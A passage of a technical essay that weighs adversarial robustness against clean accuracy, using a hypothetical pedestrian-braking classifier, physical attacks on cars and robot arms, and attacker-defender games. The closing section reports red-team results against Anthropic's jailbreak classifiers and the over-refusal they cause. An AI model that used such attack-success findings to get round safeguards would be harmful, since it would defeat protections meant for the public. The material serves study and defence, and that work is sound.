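Leaving the model undefended is also unsafe. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025) tested OpenPilot in simulation. OpenPilot drove without accidents in most scenarios when it was not attacked, but every attacked run ended in an accident when no other safety function could intervene.

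### Newer tests on robot arms

Recent robot arms often use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Attacks on these models have worked outside simulation. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a printed patch placed in the workspace cut a physical arm's success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition.

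Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, measured both the benefit and the drawback of a defence on a physical robot arm. In their attack, a computer chooses the colour, brightness, height and beam width of a spotlight to disturb the robot. To defend against it, they trained the model SmolVLA on pictures with random changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. The table gives success rates without and with the spotlight.

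| Training | Simulated object tasks | Physical tasks that depend on colour |
|---|---|---|
| No colour changes | 89.4% / 0% | 78.8% / 21.3% |
| Random changes, including hue | 89.8% / 93.2% | 48.8% / 37.5% |
| Random changes, hue fixed | not tested | 95.0% / 88.8% |

The defence does not seem to lower success in the simulator. The physical arm had to pick up either a red or a blue ball as instructed, and there the defence lowered success in normal light by 30 points. In 90% of the failures, the arm grasped the wrong ball. Changing the hue of a training image can turn a red ball blue, while the target movement stays the same. This is the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found with digits. The simulated tasks rarely depend on colour alone, and the defended model did equally well on them with grey pictures.

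Keeping the hue fixed removed the problem and raised success both with and without the attack. On a second model, π0.5, the same training raised success under attack from 18.8% to 55.0%. Success in normal light went from 47.5% to 51.3%, a change within the margin of error. A defence can therefore help a real robot without a measurable loss in ordinary use. However, Watanabe and colleagues used random changes instead of searching for the worst one, and their attacker could not adjust the lamp during a run. Their result does not change the conclusion about adversarial training against small pixel changes.

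A model can also resist unintended changes with little loss of performance on the original tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success on simulated tasks with altered lighting, camera position, instructions and other conditions. On the original tasks, it reports 98.2%, compared with 98.6% for the best competing model. However, success was only 60.9% when the camera was moved, and none of the changes was an attack.

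### A closed-loop test for the brake

The manufacturer should run the ordinary and the robust model through the same simulated situations, each with and without attacks, and count collisions with people separately from needless hard braking. The situations must also include cues that the model may have stopped using after robust training, such as the faint contrast between a dark coat and a dark hedge. Otherwise the defence will appear to have no drawbacks.

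If the ordinary model hits a person in 1% of runs and the robust model in 2%, the team needs about 2,300 runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It can reduce that number by choosing situations that are difficult for both models, if it reweights the results afterwards, as with deliberately collected night pictures.

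## Decision models for choosing how much robustness to accept

Whether a manufacturer should install the ordinary or the robust model depends on the attack rate and on how much harm each kind of error causes. Hoffman (2021), in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defense*, compares two self-driving systems: one that crashes once in a million miles under normal conditions, and one that crashes once in 100,000 miles but is harder to attack. The second has nine more ordinary crashes per million miles, so it is safer only if it prevents more than nine crashes from attacks over that distance.

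### The break-even attack rate

Let p be the attack rate, c_n the cost of an error on an ordinary input and c_a the cost of an error on an attacked one. The costs can be in money, injuries or any other unit, as long as both use the same one. If the ordinary model has clean accuracy A and robust accuracy R, the expected costs per input are

$$\text{ordinary model:}\quad (1-p)\,c_n\,(1-A)+p\,c_a\,(1-R)$$

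$$\text{robust model:}\quad (1-p)\,c_n\,(1-A+z)+p\,c_a\,(1-R-g)$$

where z is the drop in clean accuracy and g is the gain in robust accuracy. Subtracting one line from the other removes A and R. The robust model is better when p·c_a·g is greater than (1−p)·c_n·z, which means

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\;>\;\frac{c_n}{c_a}\cdot\frac{z}{g}$$

The left side is the odds of an attack, or the number of attacked inputs per ordinary input.

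For the braking classifier, the robust model's error rate is 0.03 higher on ordinary pictures (z) and 0.60 lower on attacked ones (g), so z/g is 0.05. If errors on both kinds of picture are equally harmful, the robust model is better when there is more than one attacked picture for every 20 ordinary ones, an attack rate of about 4.8%. At that rate, with 20,000 ordinary and 1,000 attacked pictures, the ordinary model makes 400 + 950 errors and the robust model makes 1,000 + 350, a total of 1,350 each.

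If an error under attack is treated as 100 times as bad as one without an attack, the threshold falls to about one picture in 2,000. The manufacturer would have to justify that ratio, because a pedestrian suffers the same injury whatever caused the miss. It could argue that an attacker can choose a moment when the car is travelling fast, or that a pattern that fools one car will fool every car with the same weights.

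The safety team cares most about missed people, and the robust model misses 12 percentage points more of them on ordinary pictures. If g is still 0.60, the threshold odds are four times as high:

| | All errors, z = 0.03 | Missed people, z = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | 4.8% (1 in 21) | 16.7% (1 in 6) |
| Errors under attack cost 100 times as much | about 1 in 2,000 | about 1 in 500 |

In the last column, p is the share of pictures of people that an attacker has altered. People appear in only a tenth of ordinary pictures, so an attack on one in six pictures of people affects about 2% of all pictures. A team that compares a threshold from one column with an attack rate from the other will get the wrong answer. The team should also measure g on pictures of people, since the gain there may be smaller than average.

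Counting errors per encounter would be better than counting them per picture. A coat with an adversarial pattern appears in every picture of its wearer, whereas an ordinary miss may affect only one, so the two kinds of error can differ in how often they lead to a collision.

### Choosing among several models

A developer who trains with different budgets can choose among more than two models. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reproduce an early comparison of one ordinary and two robust models. One robust model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. The other was not the best choice at any attack rate, although it had better clean accuracy than the first robust model and better robust accuracy than the ordinary one.

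*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) did the same for published CIFAR-10 models, with equal costs. In one comparison, the ordinary model was best below an attack rate of about 17%. In another, it was best below about 10%, one robust model was best between about 10% and 30%, and a second robust model was best above that. Two other robust models were never the best.

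Suppose the brake's developer trains an intermediate model with 97% clean accuracy, a third of the way from the ordinary model's 98% to the robust model's 95%. To be the best of the three at some attack rate, it needs a robust accuracy more than a third of the way from the ordinary model's 5% to the robust model's 65%, which means above 25%. With a robust accuracy of 40% and equal costs, it is the best for attack rates between 2.8% and 7.4%.

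### The case for keeping the accurate model

Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, use a special case of this rule. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and that the robust model is as accurate under attack as on ordinary inputs. R is then 0 and g is A − z. Their first equation sets the expected costs equal:

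$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p\;=\;c_n(1-p)(1-A+z)+c_a\,p\,(1-A+z)$$

With equal costs, this simplifies to z = pA. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust model can lose at most 0.95 percentage points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. An assessor should work from this first equation, because the second appears to omit a factor of z and the third has a minus sign where the algebra gives a plus.

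These assumptions favour the robust model. Under them, the brake's threshold would be 3.1%, compared with 4.8% when the calculation uses the robust model's 65% accuracy under attack. The result also depends heavily on the cost ratio. If errors under attack cost 100 times as much, a robust model with only 47% accuracy is acceptable under the equation in the same example.

Raff and colleagues then add the extra cost of robust training, which they put at 100 to over 1,000 times the usual computation. Let D be this extra cost divided by the number of predictions. With equal costs, robust training is worthwhile only if an error costs more than D/(pA − z). In their example, an error would have to cost more than 222 times D to justify a robust model with 94.5% accuracy. The extra cost can rule out robust training for a small company, but it matters little for a million cars that each drive an hour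 a day and process ten pictures a second, because it is spread over 36 billion predictions a day.

Raff and colleagues conclude that most organisations should keep the accurate model and reduce p in other ways. Their main argument is that attackers usually have an easier route. For example, somebody who can get into a hospital's systems to alter a scan could change the diagnosis in the patient's record instead. They also cite experiments in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers with full knowledge. If the same held for the brake, g would be at most 0.33, and the equal-cost threshold would rise to at least 8.3%.

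The paper claims that robustness helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate. This doesn't follow from its decision model, in which the benefit of robustness is proportional to pA − z and so grows with the ordinary model's accuracy, A.

Their alternatives include making users register before they can submit inputs, retraining the model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and checking a random sample of predictions by hand. Registration doesn't work for a car maker, which can't control who walks in front of the camera. Regular retraining is possible, but each new set of weights needs new evidence for both claims. Checking a sample is more practical, because it puts an upper limit on p. If reviewers find no attacks in about 60 randomly chosen pictures, they can be 95% confident that the attack rate was below 4.8%. Ruling out a rate of one in 2,000 with the same confidence takes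 about 6,000 pictures. But the reviewers have to be able to recognise an attack, which is difficult if the change is invisible, and the result only covers the period they sampled.

Raff and colleagues make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They also accept that robustness may be worthwhile when c_a is far above c_n. For example, a bank can often recover the money from a loan it approved by mistake, but not if a fraudster has already moved it to an uncooperative country. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies close the easier routes, and recommend including robustness in long-term plans.

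### Attacks that the gain does not cover

The gain g applies only to the kind of attack used in the test. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking over a stop sign is easier than designing a subtle sticker for it and works against any classifier. Robust training does not protect against such attacks, so an estimate of p should leave them out.

An attacker can also leave the input unaltered and wait for one that the model gets wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Robust training makes the car less secure against this attack because it lowers the braking model's clean accuracy. With random pictures, an attacker would need 50 attempts on average to find an error in the ordinary model but only 20 for the robust one.

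Ian Goodfellow, a member of the same team, disagreed with the emphasis on the number of errors. Security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. He thought it unrealistic to assume that attackers are either never or always present, and wanted developers to approximate the conditions of actual use.

### When attackers respond to the choice

Attackers can choose when to attack and which cars to target, but the break-even rule treats p as a fixed property of the road, like the frequency of rain. The rule's attack term multiplies the attack rate by the chance of success and the cost. Cox (2008) examined this type of formula for terrorism in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*. *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (2018) summarises Cox's objection that attackers who think a defender is vigilant will turn to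 another target, which makes the defender's estimate of the attack probability largely meaningless.

Suppose attackers would alter 4% of the pictures that ordinary cars see but only 1% of those that robust cars see. With equal costs, the expected errors per 1,000 pictures are:

| | Attack rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 4% | 57 |
| Robust model, if attackers did not respond | 4% | 62 |
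| Robust model, with fewer attacks | 1% | 53 |

The fixed-rate rule favors the ordinary model, but the robust one is better once the attackers' response is included. Even if robust cars attracted no attacks, though, the ordinary model would still be better wherever its attack rate was below 3.2%. If the attackers move on to another maker's cars, the manufacturer gains more than the public does.

Cox and colleagues recommend a two-level model in a passage in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*. The defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence that leaves the defender best off after that response. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) takes the same approach, calculating the attacker's expected benefit from each attack under each set of defences.

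Samsinger and colleagues work out when an attack pays. Let O be the attacker's cost per attempt, R₊ the reward for success and R₋ the penalty for failure. Attacking is profitable if the success rate is above

$$\mu=\frac{O+R_-}{R_++R_-}$$

If a successful attack is worth 100 to the attacker, an attempt costs 10 and a failure brings an expected punishment of 80, the break-even success rate μ is 90/180, or 0.5. Attacks are therefore profitable against the ordinary brake, where 95% succeed, but not against the robust brake, where 35% do.

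If neither side knows what the other has chosen, installing the same model in every car is not stable. If every car has the ordinary model, attackers attack, which gives the manufacturer a reason to switch to the robust one. The attackers then stop, and the manufacturer has a reason to switch back. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its own strategy alone. Here the manufacturer installs the ordinary model in a random 25% of cars, so that attacks succeed exactly half the time, and attackers alter 4.8% of pictures. That 4.8% is the break-even rate, because at any other attack rate the manufacturer would prefer one model to the other. The calculation now produces the attack rate, which the original rule required as an input.

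Samsinger and colleagues doubt that such equilibria occur in practice, because a small change by either side leads the other to abandon its mixture. They expect μ to be close to zero, since attacks need few resources and are rarely punished. Attackers then alter every input they can reach, even against the robust brake. Under equal costs, the manufacturer should keep the ordinary model if attackers can reach less than 4.8% of pictures, and install the robust one otherwise.

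### Announcing the defence or keeping it secret

A manufacturer normally chooses its model first, and attackers can buy the car and study it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. With μ at 0.5, equal costs and attackers who can reach up to 10% of pictures, the results for the brake are:

| Manufacturer's choice | Attackers' response | Errors per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model in every car, announced | Attack 10% of pictures | 113 |
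| Secret mixture (Nash equilibrium) | Attack 4.8% of pictures | 64 |
| Robust model in every car, announced | No attacks | 50 |
| Robust model in slightly over 75% of cars, announced | No attacks | about 43 |

Announcing the defence helps here because it deters attackers. The last option does best because a quarter of the cars keep the more accurate model, but it works only while attackers can't identify those cars. If they can, they will attack only those. Each car must also meet the safety and security claims, and a good fleet average doesn't show that it does.

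If exactly 75% of cars have the robust model, the attackers are indifferent between attacking and not attacking. Pessimistic bilevel optimisation, the approach in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), assumes that an indifferent attacker does whatever is worst for the defender. The manufacturer would therefore install the robust model in more than 75% of cars.

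Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, reach the opposite conclusion about announcements. In their game, attackers alter every input and nothing deters them. They can't examine the defender's model, so they prepare each attack on a substitute, which can be ordinary or robust. The researchers tested nine attacks on 181 models in total. These are the average error rates for one of the attacks on ImageNet:

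| Attack prepared on | Ordinary models | Robust models |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary substitute | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| A robust substitute | 34.8% | 36.4% |

Attackers do better when their substitute model is the same kind as the defender's. A defender known to use a robust model has an error rate of 36.4%, but can lower it to 36.1% by secretly using an ordinary model 21.5% of the time. When attackers can also choose among all nine attacks, the best share for the ordinary model is 11.7%, and announcing the choice of model raises the defender's error rate by only 0.18 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the defender should always use a robust model, and announcing this does not raise the error rate.

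The two results differ because attackers in the brake example have costs and can give up. Against attackers who never give up, a mixture would help the brake only if attacks prepared on a robust substitute fooled the ordinary model less often than they fooled the robust one. Even then, the ImageNet figures suggest the benefit would be small, and the manufacturer would have to test and justify two models.

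### When nobody knows the attack rate

These games assume that each side knows the other's costs and rewards. In *Adversarial Machine Learning: Bayesian Perspectives*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) doubt this holds in security, because attackers try to hide information. They propose adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender uses probabilities to describe its uncertainty about the attacker. According to *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (2020), these probabilities cover the attacker's aims, abilities and way of reasoning. The defender uses them to estimate how likely each possible attack is, then chooses the option with the best expected result.

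For the brake, suppose the team has no idea how cautious attackers are and treats every value of μ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. There is then a 95% chance that attacking the ordinary model pays and a 35% chance that attacking the robust one does. If attackers can reach a share r of pictures, and alter all of them whenever it pays, the expected error rates are

$$\text{ordinary: } 0.02+0.8835\,r\qquad\qquad \text{robust: } 0.05+0.105\,r$$

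The robust model is better if r is above about 3.9%. This threshold is lower than the fixed-rate rule's 4.8% because the calculation includes the chance that the robust model deters attackers.

Uncertainty about p itself is easier to handle if the attack rate doesn't depend on the model. Expected cost is then linear in p, so only the average of the team's estimates matters. That average can be far from the most likely value. Suppose the team is 90% sure that p is one in 100,000 but sees a 10% chance that a widely shared attack will raise it to 1%. The average is about one in 1,000. If errors under attack are 100 times as costly, this is above the all-errors threshold of one in 2,000, so the team should choose the robust model. If the same estimates apply to pictures of people, the average is below the missed-person threshold of one in 500, so the team should choose the ordinary model. The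 average depends almost entirely on the 10% estimate, for which the team may have little evidence.

The break-even rule is still useful in this situation because it only requires judging whether the attack rate could exceed a threshold, not estimating the rate itself. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* applies this reasoning to the increase in US security spending after the attacks of September 2001. To be cost-effective, the extra measures would have had to stop 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year, which is easy to doubt without a precise estimate of the attack rate. For the brake, an attack rate above 16.7% of all pictures of people might be equally easy to rule out, but a rate above one in 500 or one in 2,000 is not.

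### Rare catastrophes and worst cases

Ten collisions every year and a 1% yearly chance of 1,000 collisions have the same expected cost, but regulators and the public may not see them as equally bad. Ordinary errors are likely to be spread over many times and places, whereas an attack that works on one car can be repeated on the whole fleet in a single day. The manufacturer could raise c_a to reflect this, but one number can't show how the harm is distributed.

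A worst-case criterion assumes that attackers alter every input, so it can be applied without p or the costs. Under that assumption, the ordinary brake is wrong on 95% of pictures and the robust one on 35%, so the criterion selects the robust model. It would also select a model with 70% clean and 66% robust accuracy over the current robust model, giving up 25 points of clean accuracy for one point of robust accuracy, which few manufacturers would accept. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* calls a focus on worst cases a form of "probability neglect".

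The team can relax the criterion by assuming the highest plausible attack rate instead of 100%. For example, if a sample check and a study of likely attackers indicate that the attack rate p is at most 2%, the ordinary model is better when errors under attack are as serious as other errors, and the robust model is better when they are 100 times as serious.

Another compromise is to assume a narrower range of attacker goals. Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, note that adversarial training prepares a model for an attacker who benefits from any error. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model had a clean accuracy of 79.8%, 13.3 points below the ordinary model's 93.1%. The adversarially trained model's accuracy was 45.5% against an attacker who wanted any error, but averaged 69.9% against attackers who wanted one particular wrong answer for each class.

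One proposal is for developers to list the aims an attacker might plausibly have, called an incentive uncertainty set, and train only against those. A set with every possible aim gives ordinary adversarial training, and an empty set gives training without any defence. Smaller sets allow higher clean accuracy, but the model may be vulnerable if the developer has misjudged the attacker.

An attacker can aim for only two kinds of error in the brake, missed people and false alarms. If the security team decides that attackers want to hide people, not cause false alarms, the developer could alter only the pictures of people during training. The model would probably lean towards reporting a person, which might reduce the extra misses on ordinary pictures and increase false alarms. Nobody has tested this on the brake, and training this way would leave the car open to an attacker who wants it to brake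 hard in front of a lorry.

A manufacturer can also first exclude every model that fails the acceptance criterion for the safety claim or the limit on successful attacks in the security claim, and then choose the remaining model with the lowest expected cost. If the brake needs a clean accuracy of at least 94% and a robust accuracy of at least 60%, only the robust model qualifies, whatever the attack rate. If the minimum clean accuracy is instead 97%, neither model qualifies, whatever the estimates of p and the costs. The manufacturer then has to find a better model or add a safeguard, such as a second sensor, that lets it justify different limits for the camera.

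## Evidence from deployed systems on attacks and on the price of defences

The break-even rule requires an estimate of the attack rate, which is the share of inputs that attackers alter. Most of the published evidence on this rate consists of case reports, surveys and tests in which researchers played the attacker. These sources show what kinds of attack happen and how often an attempt succeeds, but they rarely give the attack rate.

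### Eight reported cases

Raff and colleagues looked for attacks carried out with harmful intent against real organisations. They started with the case studies in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems kept by the US non-profit MITRE. They removed cases that no other source described in detail or that relied on human effort alone, such as Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages. They then added well-known papers that describe their attacks as practical or real-world, for a total of eight cases.

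| Case | Who was behind it | Main remedy suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirus product accepts malware | Outsiders, who told the maker | Robust model |
| Face-recognition company exposes its code and training data | Outsiders, who told the company | Better data security, then a robust model |
| Spam filter lets unwanted email through | Outsiders, who told the maker | None, because other parts of the filter still worked |
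| Copy of a translation model | Academics | None |
| Hat that defeats face recognition | Academics | Human check of the picture |
| False speaker passes a voice check | Academics | Accept only registered devices |
| Fraud against a Chinese tax office | Criminals | Registration in person and a cryptographic key |
| Bing copies Google's search results | Microsoft, according to Google (Microsoft denied it) | None |

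Only the tax fraud was clearly malicious. The criminals used deepfakes to pass a face-recognition check as other people and obtained $77 million. Deepfakes are not slight alterations of a genuine picture, so adversarial training with a small perturbation budget would probably not have stopped the fraud. The eight cases therefore include no confirmed criminal use of the small alterations on which robust accuracy is usually measured.

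Raff and colleagues found robust models most useful when attackers have stolen data in a security breach and can use it to study the model, or when a company has to give its model to users, who can take it apart. A car maker is in the second situation because every buyer receives the braking model with the car. The general advice to keep the accurate model is therefore weaker for a braking model than for one that stays on its owner's servers.

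### Measures outside the model

In most of the eight cases, Raff and colleagues would rather change the system around the model. Besides registering users and retraining regularly, a company can add hand-written rules that an attacker can't easily get around. It can also look for customers who behave unusually. For example, a translation customer who seems to live in France but requests many language pairs without French may be trying to copy the model.

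Other measures protect the data. A company can digitally sign each training example together with its label, so that any later change to either can be detected. It can also keep the original data offline and put hidden marks in the working copy, which helps it recognise stolen data.

Signatures would protect the braking classifier's training pictures but would not stop a patterned coat from fooling it on the street. A more promising defence is a hand-written rule that makes the car brake whenever the radar reports an obstacle close ahead, whatever the classifier outputs. The team would not have to repeat its accuracy tests, because the rule leaves the classifier's weights unchanged, but it would have to count the false alarms that the rule adds.

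Facebook's spam detection combines many such measures. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that the first layers block large-scale attacks, and only a few events reach the deep-learning model at the bottom. An attacker has to get past every layer. The system also delays its response, which makes it harder for attackers to learn from each attempt. A braking system can't do this, since it has to act at once and anyone nearby can see whether the car brakes.

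### Surveys of practitioners

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström et al., 2020) reports interviews with developers and security staff at 28 organisations, 22 of them in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare. Of the 25 organisations that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. (The paper's introduction says 25 of 28, but its table supports the lower figure.) Only five organisations had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to such attacks.

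When asked which attack would affect them most, ten organisations chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples. None chose adversarial examples in the physical world. The researchers suggest this may be because none of the organisations had products such as cars or drones, so the answers are weak evidence about the risk to a car maker.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners. Of these, 24 said that somebody had circumvented one of their AI systems, and the researchers sorted their descriptions as follows:

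| Description | Replies |
|---|---|
| Evasion attack | 3 |
| Poisoning attack | 2 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security problem, such as stolen computing time | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

Two of the survey's three evasion reports concerned image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles that led to dangerous path planning. The respondents doubted that anyone had caused these errors on purpose. The third concerned job seekers who adapted their applications to a recruitment system. Only in the third does the intent seem clear, and it did not involve small changes to images.

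This count may be incomplete, because another practitioner, answering a later question, described users who tested comments against an abuse filter and shared what they learned. The sample is also unlikely to be typical. The researchers recruited from their own contacts and from online communities, including one for a robustness-testing toolkit, and several people declined because they felt they knew too little. Practitioners in general may be less likely to recognise an attack than those in the sample.

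About half of the respondents thought an attack in the next 12 months unlikely, and 17% thought it likely. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that low concern may be justified, because companies give outsiders little access to their models. But anyone on the street can put something in front of a car's camera. Low concern can also come from inattention. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites earlier interviews with 72 practitioners, which found that awareness of security threats was low because companies put functionality first.

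None of these surveys gives an attack rate, because they count people or organisations that remember an attack rather than altered inputs. One practitioner may be responsible for a system that processes millions of inputs a day.

### Incident records

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of AI failures that journalists, users and researchers submit. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) extracted 1,130 incidents of many kinds up to December 2024 and linked 320 of them to 47 AI vendors. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the database for their 2023 study and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

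They also obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning model detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022, the model was unsure of about 9,000 pages, and experts had to check them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small part of the rest, and the website of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The attackers had used simple tricks known for decades.

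However, the company sent experts only the pages its model was uncertain about. If an attacker had made the model confidently accept a phishing page, that page would not have been among the 9,000. The sample therefore leaves out the most successful attacks, which are also the most likely to involve careful computation. The researchers say they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute their changes.

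The attack rate in phishing is also a poor guide to the rate on roads. A phishing detector exists to find attackers, so many of its inputs come from people who want to fool it, whereas most people who walk past a car have no interest in fooling its classifier. Hoffman adds that attackers can probe phishing defences constantly and learn from one another's successes.

### What a short record can hide

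An attack enters a public database only if the victim notices the error, recognises it as deliberate and lets somebody report it. Suppose each of these happens one time in ten. Only one in 1,000 attacks would then reach the database, and even if it had no entries, there could have been up to about 3,000 attacks (at 95% confidence). The shares are invented, but the interviews suggest that the first two may be low. An evasion attack on a car would be especially easy to overlook, because the result looks like an ordinary missed detection unless somebody examines the images.

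The short record of attacks is some evidence that deadly ones have been rare. Investigators look closely at fatal crashes involving automated driving, so a long series of deadly attacks would probably have come to light. The record is much weaker evidence about attacks that cause needless braking or a near miss. It also comes from a period when few cars relied on these models and attackers had less to gain.

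A random audit avoids the problem of reporting because the manufacturer chooses the pictures itself. If reviewers recognise a share s of all attacks and find none in n randomly chosen pictures, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the attack rate p satisfies

$$p\;\lesssim\;\frac{3}{n\,s}$$

Ruling out a rate of one in 2,000 with 6,000 pictures therefore requires reviewers who recognise every attack. If they recognise only a fifth of attacks, the ceiling is one in 400, and the manufacturer would need 30,000 pictures to lower it to one in 2,000. The manufacturer can estimate s by secretly adding pictures that its security team has altered. Real attackers may use changes that the team hasn't thought of, in which case s is lower than the estimate and the true ceiling is higher.

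If a million cars process 36 billion pictures a day, even a ceiling of one attack in 2,000 pictures allows 18 million attacked pictures a day. So the audit can help the manufacturer choose between two models, but it can't show that attacks are too rare to matter for the security claim. The audited pictures should also come from many cars and places.

### Physical attacks on commercial cars

Tests on real products measure how often attempted attacks succeed, not how often anyone attempts them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system, a car's traffic-sign recognition. For several years, such tests covered only one car model at a time.

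*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The researchers used three published attacks to try to stop the cars from recognising stop signs and speed-limit signs, without any knowledge of the cars' software. Of the 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested the attacks on academic models.

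The other two combinations, both against stop-sign recognition in the same car, succeeded every time. One of the attacks had succeeded less than 20% of the time in its original paper, so laboratory results can underestimate the danger to a particular product as well as overestimate it.

The researchers ran each combination only three times, so one that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 63%, and one that succeeded every time could have a rate as low as 37%. They drove at 5 mph on sunny afternoons and recorded whether the car displayed the sign, not whether it stopped.

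Sign memory may explain part of the low success rate. Three of the four cars still had a sign in memory a minute after the camera had seen it for only one second, and they cleared it only after driving past its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign. When Wang and colleagues took this into account, the success rates of some published attacks fell from 50–90% to at most 6.6%, even for attackers who knew the model. Memory helps attacks that make a car detect a nonexistent sign, because one false detection is enough.

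A braking system that stored pedestrian detections would face the same trade-off, missing fewer people but raising more false alarms. It also couldn't store each detection for long because pedestrians, unlike traffic signs, move.

If attacks on the ordinary brake succeeded only 6.67% of the time, robust training could prevent errors on at most that share of attacked pictures. If all errors were equally harmful, the break-even attack rate would rise from 4.8% to about 31%. But the average success rate is misleading when an attacker can buy a car and test it first. The relevant result for the manufacturer of the vulnerable car is the attack that worked all three times it was tried.

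### Safeguards on language models

Developers of language models have published both how a defence affects ordinary use and how well it resists attack, which car makers generally have not done. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses separate classifiers to block answers that could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around such protection, corresponds to an error under attack, and the refusal of a harmless request corresponds to an error on an ordinary input.

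Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers lowered the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% in tests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they also increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The refusal figure comes from a random sample of 5,000 conversations, so the increase amounts to about 19 conversations, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant.

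*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs. Paid testers tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions, and an attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities / attempts | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost of the safeguard (first design = 100) |
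|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of prompt and answer | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One check of both together | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap check, then a stronger one if needed | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Same, with a first check that reads the model's internal state | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The three newer designs refuse less traffic than the first, and testers found fewer vulnerabilities per attempt. Better design thus seems to have improved both properties, much as extra data did on the image benchmarks. The evidence on attacks is weak, though, because one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is not reliably different from 13 in 695,000, and the questions and rewards varied between tests. Expert testers outside the reward programme also found attacks on the third design that worked across all the questions.

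The last design's refusal rate was measured over a month of real traffic, starting in December 2025. Anthropic says the design refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues counted every query that the classifier flagged, including any harmful ones, so wrongful refusals make up at most 0.05% of traffic. Their own version of the first design refused 0.073%, so the drop from that figure is only about a third.

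The 0.05% is also an upper limit on the attacks that the classifier caught, which makes it one of the few published figures related to an attack rate. It covers only one subject area and excludes attacks that the classifier missed.

An average over all traffic can hide a defence's much greater burden on one group of users, just as clean accuracy can hide missed pedestrians. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. In terms of the decision models, it judged that an error under attack would do far more harm than an ordinary one.

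An update in August 2026 reduced these biology fallbacks by about 85%, but the model still did not answer professional questions in fields such as virology and toxicology. The announcement doesn't give the original number of fallbacks, so nobody outside the company can tell how many remain. It also doesn't report attack resistance before and after the change, so it doesn't show whether the improvement for ordinary users reduced security.

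As a precaution, Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this band of requests a "safety margin". It made the margin for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers wider than for earlier models. A developer can widen or narrow such a margin without retraining the main model.

Safeguards can also hinder evaluation. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully test Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model. An assessor measuring the accuracy of such a system has to record which model gave each answer.

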